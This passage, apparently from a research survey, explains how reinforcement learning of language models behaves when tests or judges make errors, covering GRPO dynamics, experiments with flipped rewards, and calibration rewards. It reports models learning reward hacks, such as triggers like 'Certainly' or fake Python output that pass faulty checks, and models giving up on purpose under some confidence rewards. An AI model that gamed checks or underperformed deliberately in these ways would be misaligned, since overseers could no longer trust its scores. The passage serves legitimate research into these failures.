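The enormous rewards of the previous section cannot occur if every answer earns either 1 or 0. Developers often train language models this way on tasks with checkable answers. A program runs unit tests on the model's code, or compares its final answer in maths with a reference answer, and the model earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing. However, tests miss bugs, and matching rules reject correct answers in unexpected formats. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one study, an automated attacker was run on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and for 28.5% of them it found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

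A check's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the probability that it passes a correct answer, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the probability that it passes a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in an idealised model of training, the outcome depends on the difference J = TPR − FPR. The share of wrong answers falls towards zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and rises towards one if J is negative.

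### Why the difference decides the outcome

The model is of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

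Let p be the share of wrong answers. In a large group, the pass rate is

q = (1 − p) · TPR + p · FPR = TPR − J · p,

and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantage is (TPR − q)/σ = J · p/σ for correct answers and (FPR − q)/σ = −J · (1 − p)/σ for wrong ones. The gap between them is J/σ.

Training acts on p through its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). These change at the rate −η · p(1 − p) · J/σ, where η is the learning rate, and each small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the equation of motion:

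dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

When p is between 0 and 1, every factor other than J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether wrong answers become rarer. If p is 1, it stays there because the model never produces a correct answer for training to reinforce.

Suppose correct answers pass with probability 0.7 and wrong ones with probability 0.4, so J is 0.3. When half the answers are wrong, the average advantage is +0.30 for correct answers and −0.30 for wrong ones, compared with +1 and −1 under a perfect check. Wrong answers still disappear, but more slowly. The table gives the training time in units of 1/η, starting from 50% wrong answers.

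| Target share of wrong answers | Perfect check | 0.7 against 0.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 21 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 20 | 167 | 8.5 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 1,550 | 25 |

Rad and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly 1/J, which would be 3.3 here, but their equation implies that the slowdown grows as wrong answers become rare. With a perfect check, σ shrinks towards zero when almost every answer passes, and dividing by it magnifies the few remaining differences. A check that rejects 30% of correct answers keeps σ near 0.46. Noise therefore doesn't change where training ends up, but it can make the last stage very long.

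Adding a KL penalty changes where training ends. Training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a weaker reward signal generally leaves more wrong answers at that point.

### Random errors on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the real unit test results as correct and randomly flipped them at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

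| J | False positive rate | False negative rate (1 − TPR) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction changed at J = 0, as predicted. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would catch up with the clean one.

At J = 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast the last wrong answers disappear, but their formulas make that stage faster without false negatives, which would favour the setting with only false positives. The early stage is a better explanation. When 87% of answers are wrong, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the equation makes learning 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives. With groups of eight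 answers, this advantage shrinks to about 1.25 times, because most groups in the false-negative setting contain no passing answer and so have no effect on training.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise training tolerates on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. They trained on 374 problems and evaluated the models on 90 others with uncorrupted tests. An answer's reward was the share of tests it passed, or −0.25 if it contained no code block. Each time a problem came up in the main experiment, they sampled 16 answers and, with some probability, flipped every test result for all 16.

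Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. A flip probability of ε therefore multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2ε, which equals J for this kind of noise. The table gives the best validation score of Qwen3 8B, averaged over four to six runs. The model scored 0.487 before training.

| Flip probability | J | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
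| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 |

At two fixed late checkpoints, the loss was less than 1 percentage point for flip probabilities up to 20%, and 2.0 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The model improved even at 50% because the noise did not affect the penalty for a missing code block.

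Random noise can affect training differently even when J is the same. At a flip rate of 10%, J was 0.8 in each case, but flipping whole groups gave a final score of 0.883, flipping individual answers gave 0.863, and flipping individual test results gave 0.852. The score without noise was 0.884. The effect of noise also depends on the model. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 4 points on a maths benchmark when the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4.

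Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but this experiment cannot show which kind of error is worse. With probability a, they changed all passes in a group to fails, and independently, with probability b, they changed all fails to passes. If only one of these changes happened, every answer in the group had the same reward and the model learned nothing from that group. If both happened, the rewards were reversed. A group stayed intact with probability (1 − a)(1 − b) and was reversed with probability ab, and swapping a and b changes neither probability. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as advice to prioritise precision, the share of passing answers that are correct, but Plesner and colleagues state that their results establish no such general preference.

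Two further runs used a language model as a judge, which predicted the test results instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and ended at 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The equation of motion cannot produce this pattern, called a Goodhart curve, if the error rates are constant, because J then never changes sign.

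### A rare exploit that always passes

The theory treats all wrong answers alike. This illustrative example shows what can happen when they differ. A correct answer passes the check with probability 0.7 and an ordinary wrong answer with probability 0.1, but one kind of wrong answer, the exploit, always passes. At the start, 30% of answers are correct and one in 10,000 is an exploit. J is 0.60, so the check looks good.

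For simplicity, the example uses another update that Rad and colleagues describe, in which each step maximises the reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the *current* policy. This multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. After t units of training, the shares are proportional to

- 0.3 · e^(0.7t) for correct answers,
- 0.6999 · e^(0.1t) for ordinary wrong answers,
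- 0.0001 · e^t for exploits.

| t | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Exploit | Pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 0.01% | 28% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 89.5% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 64% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 98.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 70% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 88.1% | Under 0.1% | 11.9% | 74% | −0.30 |
| 30 | 27.0% | Under 0.1% | 73.0% | 92% | −0.30 |
| 40 | 1.8% | Under 0.1% | 98.2% | 99% | −0.30 |

Accuracy peaks at t = 10.6, exactly when J reaches zero. Training removes the ordinary wrong answers first, so exploits make up a growing share of the wrong answers that remain, and the false positive rate climbs from 0.1 to almost 1. This violates the assumption that error rates stay constant within each class. Rad and colleagues note that the rates may drift and that their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment. That remains true here, but the initial value of J does not predict the long-run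 outcome, in which the answers with the highest pass rate dominate.

Making the exploit 100 times rarer would delay its takeover by only about 15 units of training. However, real training may never sample such a rare exploit, and the probability of a rare answer grows far more slowly under the basic GRPO equation than under this update. A KL penalty towards the *starting* policy can also help. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best policy is the one in the row for t = 10.

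### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately built such errors into a check. Their models added and subtracted decimal numbers, a task that can be checked perfectly. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had an accuracy of 20.6% before training. The table gives its accuracy afterwards.

| Error in the check | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
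| Half of wrong answers pass at random | 82.2% |
| Half of correct answers fail at random | 84.1% |
| Correct answers fail if they use a common formula format | 85.2% |
| Wrong answers pass if they are within 10% of the truth | 69.2% |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3% |
| Any answer containing "python" passes | 0.6% |

With "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word but still worked through the problem. Once nearly every answer passed, the groups contained no reward differences to learn from, so progress stopped. With "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the code's output.

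To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured the average advantage that answers containing a trigger phrase would have under a perfect check. Common triggers caused collapse when they tended to accompany wrong answers and a plateau when they tended to accompany correct ones. Rarer triggers that accompanied wrong answers usually faded. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it.

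The initial false positive rate poorly predicted how much the check harmed training. In one test, the check accepted wrong answers only if they erred on one particular side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers than a check that tolerated errors on both sides, but training with it ended worse.

Whether models learn an exploit and keep using it also depends on how reliably it works. When "python" made a wrong answer pass only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not learn the exploit. This fits the illustrative example, because correct answers always passed in this experiment. An exploit that passes 80% of the time can earn more reward than the average answer while most answers are wrong, but it later loses to correct answers.

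Real checks can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run judged by a language model in which 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". But persistent errors do not always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests or a stricter set with about 105 tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But on new problems, the model trained with the stricter tests was only 0.2 points better (95% upper bound: 0.75 points).

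Zhang also examined all 2,821 cases in which the original tests rewarded code that the stricter tests rejected. Nearly half of these programs were genuinely wrong. Such cases were as common at the start as after 400 steps, which suggests that the model was already making these mistakes and had not learned to make more of them. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. No theory yet describes how GRPO behaves with errors that the model can find and reproduce. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

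### Rewarding honest confidence

For one narrow goal, designers can write down a reward that gives a model no incentive to cheat. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, consider a model that answers a question and states its confidence c, between 0 and 1. It earns f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. They call the scheme *non-hackable* if it meets three conditions:

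- f rises with c, and g falls.
- A model whose answer is right with probability p earns most, on average, by stating c = p.
- The expected reward for an honest answer, c · f(c) + (1 − c) · g(c), rises with c.

The third condition is needed because a model can always make itself less accurate. Suppose a model that states its confidence honestly got a higher average reward at 10% confidence than at 30%. A model with a 30% chance of being right could then increase its reward by trying properly a third of the time, writing gibberish otherwise, and truthfully stating 10%.

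Tan and colleagues prove that a scheme meets these conditions, with ties allowed, exactly when there is a function h such that

f′(c) = (c − 1) · h(c) and g′(c) = c · h(c),

h is never positive, and f is at least as large as g as c approaches 0. If h is negative everywhere, the conditions hold without ties. The expected reward for stating c when the real probability is p has slope (c − p) · h(c). It therefore rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards. The expected reward for honesty has slope f(c) − g(c). Since f rises and g falls, this slope is never negative if it starts out that way.

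The squared-error score, also called the Brier score, makes a simple test case. Let a correct answer earn 1, and subtract k times the squared error of the stated confidence:

f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc².

The slopes are 2k(1 − c) and −2kc, so h(c) = −2k, which is negative. As c approaches 0, f approaches 1 − k and g approaches 0, so the last condition requires k to be at most 1. The expected reward for honestly reporting confidence c is c − k · c(1 − c). With k = 1, this is c², so a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.09 if it tries. With k = 2, its expected reward for trying is −0.12, which is worse than the reward of almost 0 for deliberately answering wrongly with confidence close to zero. Without the reward for correctness, the expected reward for trying is −0.21 even with k = 1.

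Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct with these rewards. The table gives its accuracy on questions about a set of texts with two sources removed at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared error, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and squared error, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

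With k = 2, accuracy fell proportionally more on harder questions, where giving up is most advantageous. The same reward barely reduced accuracy on one set of maths problems but cut it to nearly zero on another. A non-hackable scheme can also train poorly. One that meets all three conditions reached only 33% on the easy questions of the second maths set, compared with 53% for rewarding correctness alone.

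"Non-hackable" is a weaker claim here than "unhackable" in the 2022 definition, which compares every pair of policies. If accuracy is the true reward and k = 1, a policy that is right half the time but always claims 99% confidence earns about 0.01, while one that is right 40% of the time and claims 40% confidence earns 0.16. Switching from the first to the second raises the reward and lowers accuracy, so the pair of rewards is hackable in the 2022 sense. Tan and colleagues guarantee only that the best strategy is to answer as well as possible and report confidence honestly.

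The guarantee also depends on the check that marks answers as correct. In the exploit example, a correct answer passes with probability 0.7 and the exploit always passes. With k = 1, a model that honestly states its chance of passing would receive 0.49 for the correct answer and 1 for the exploit, so the confidence reward would widen the exploit's advantage from 0.3 to 0.51.
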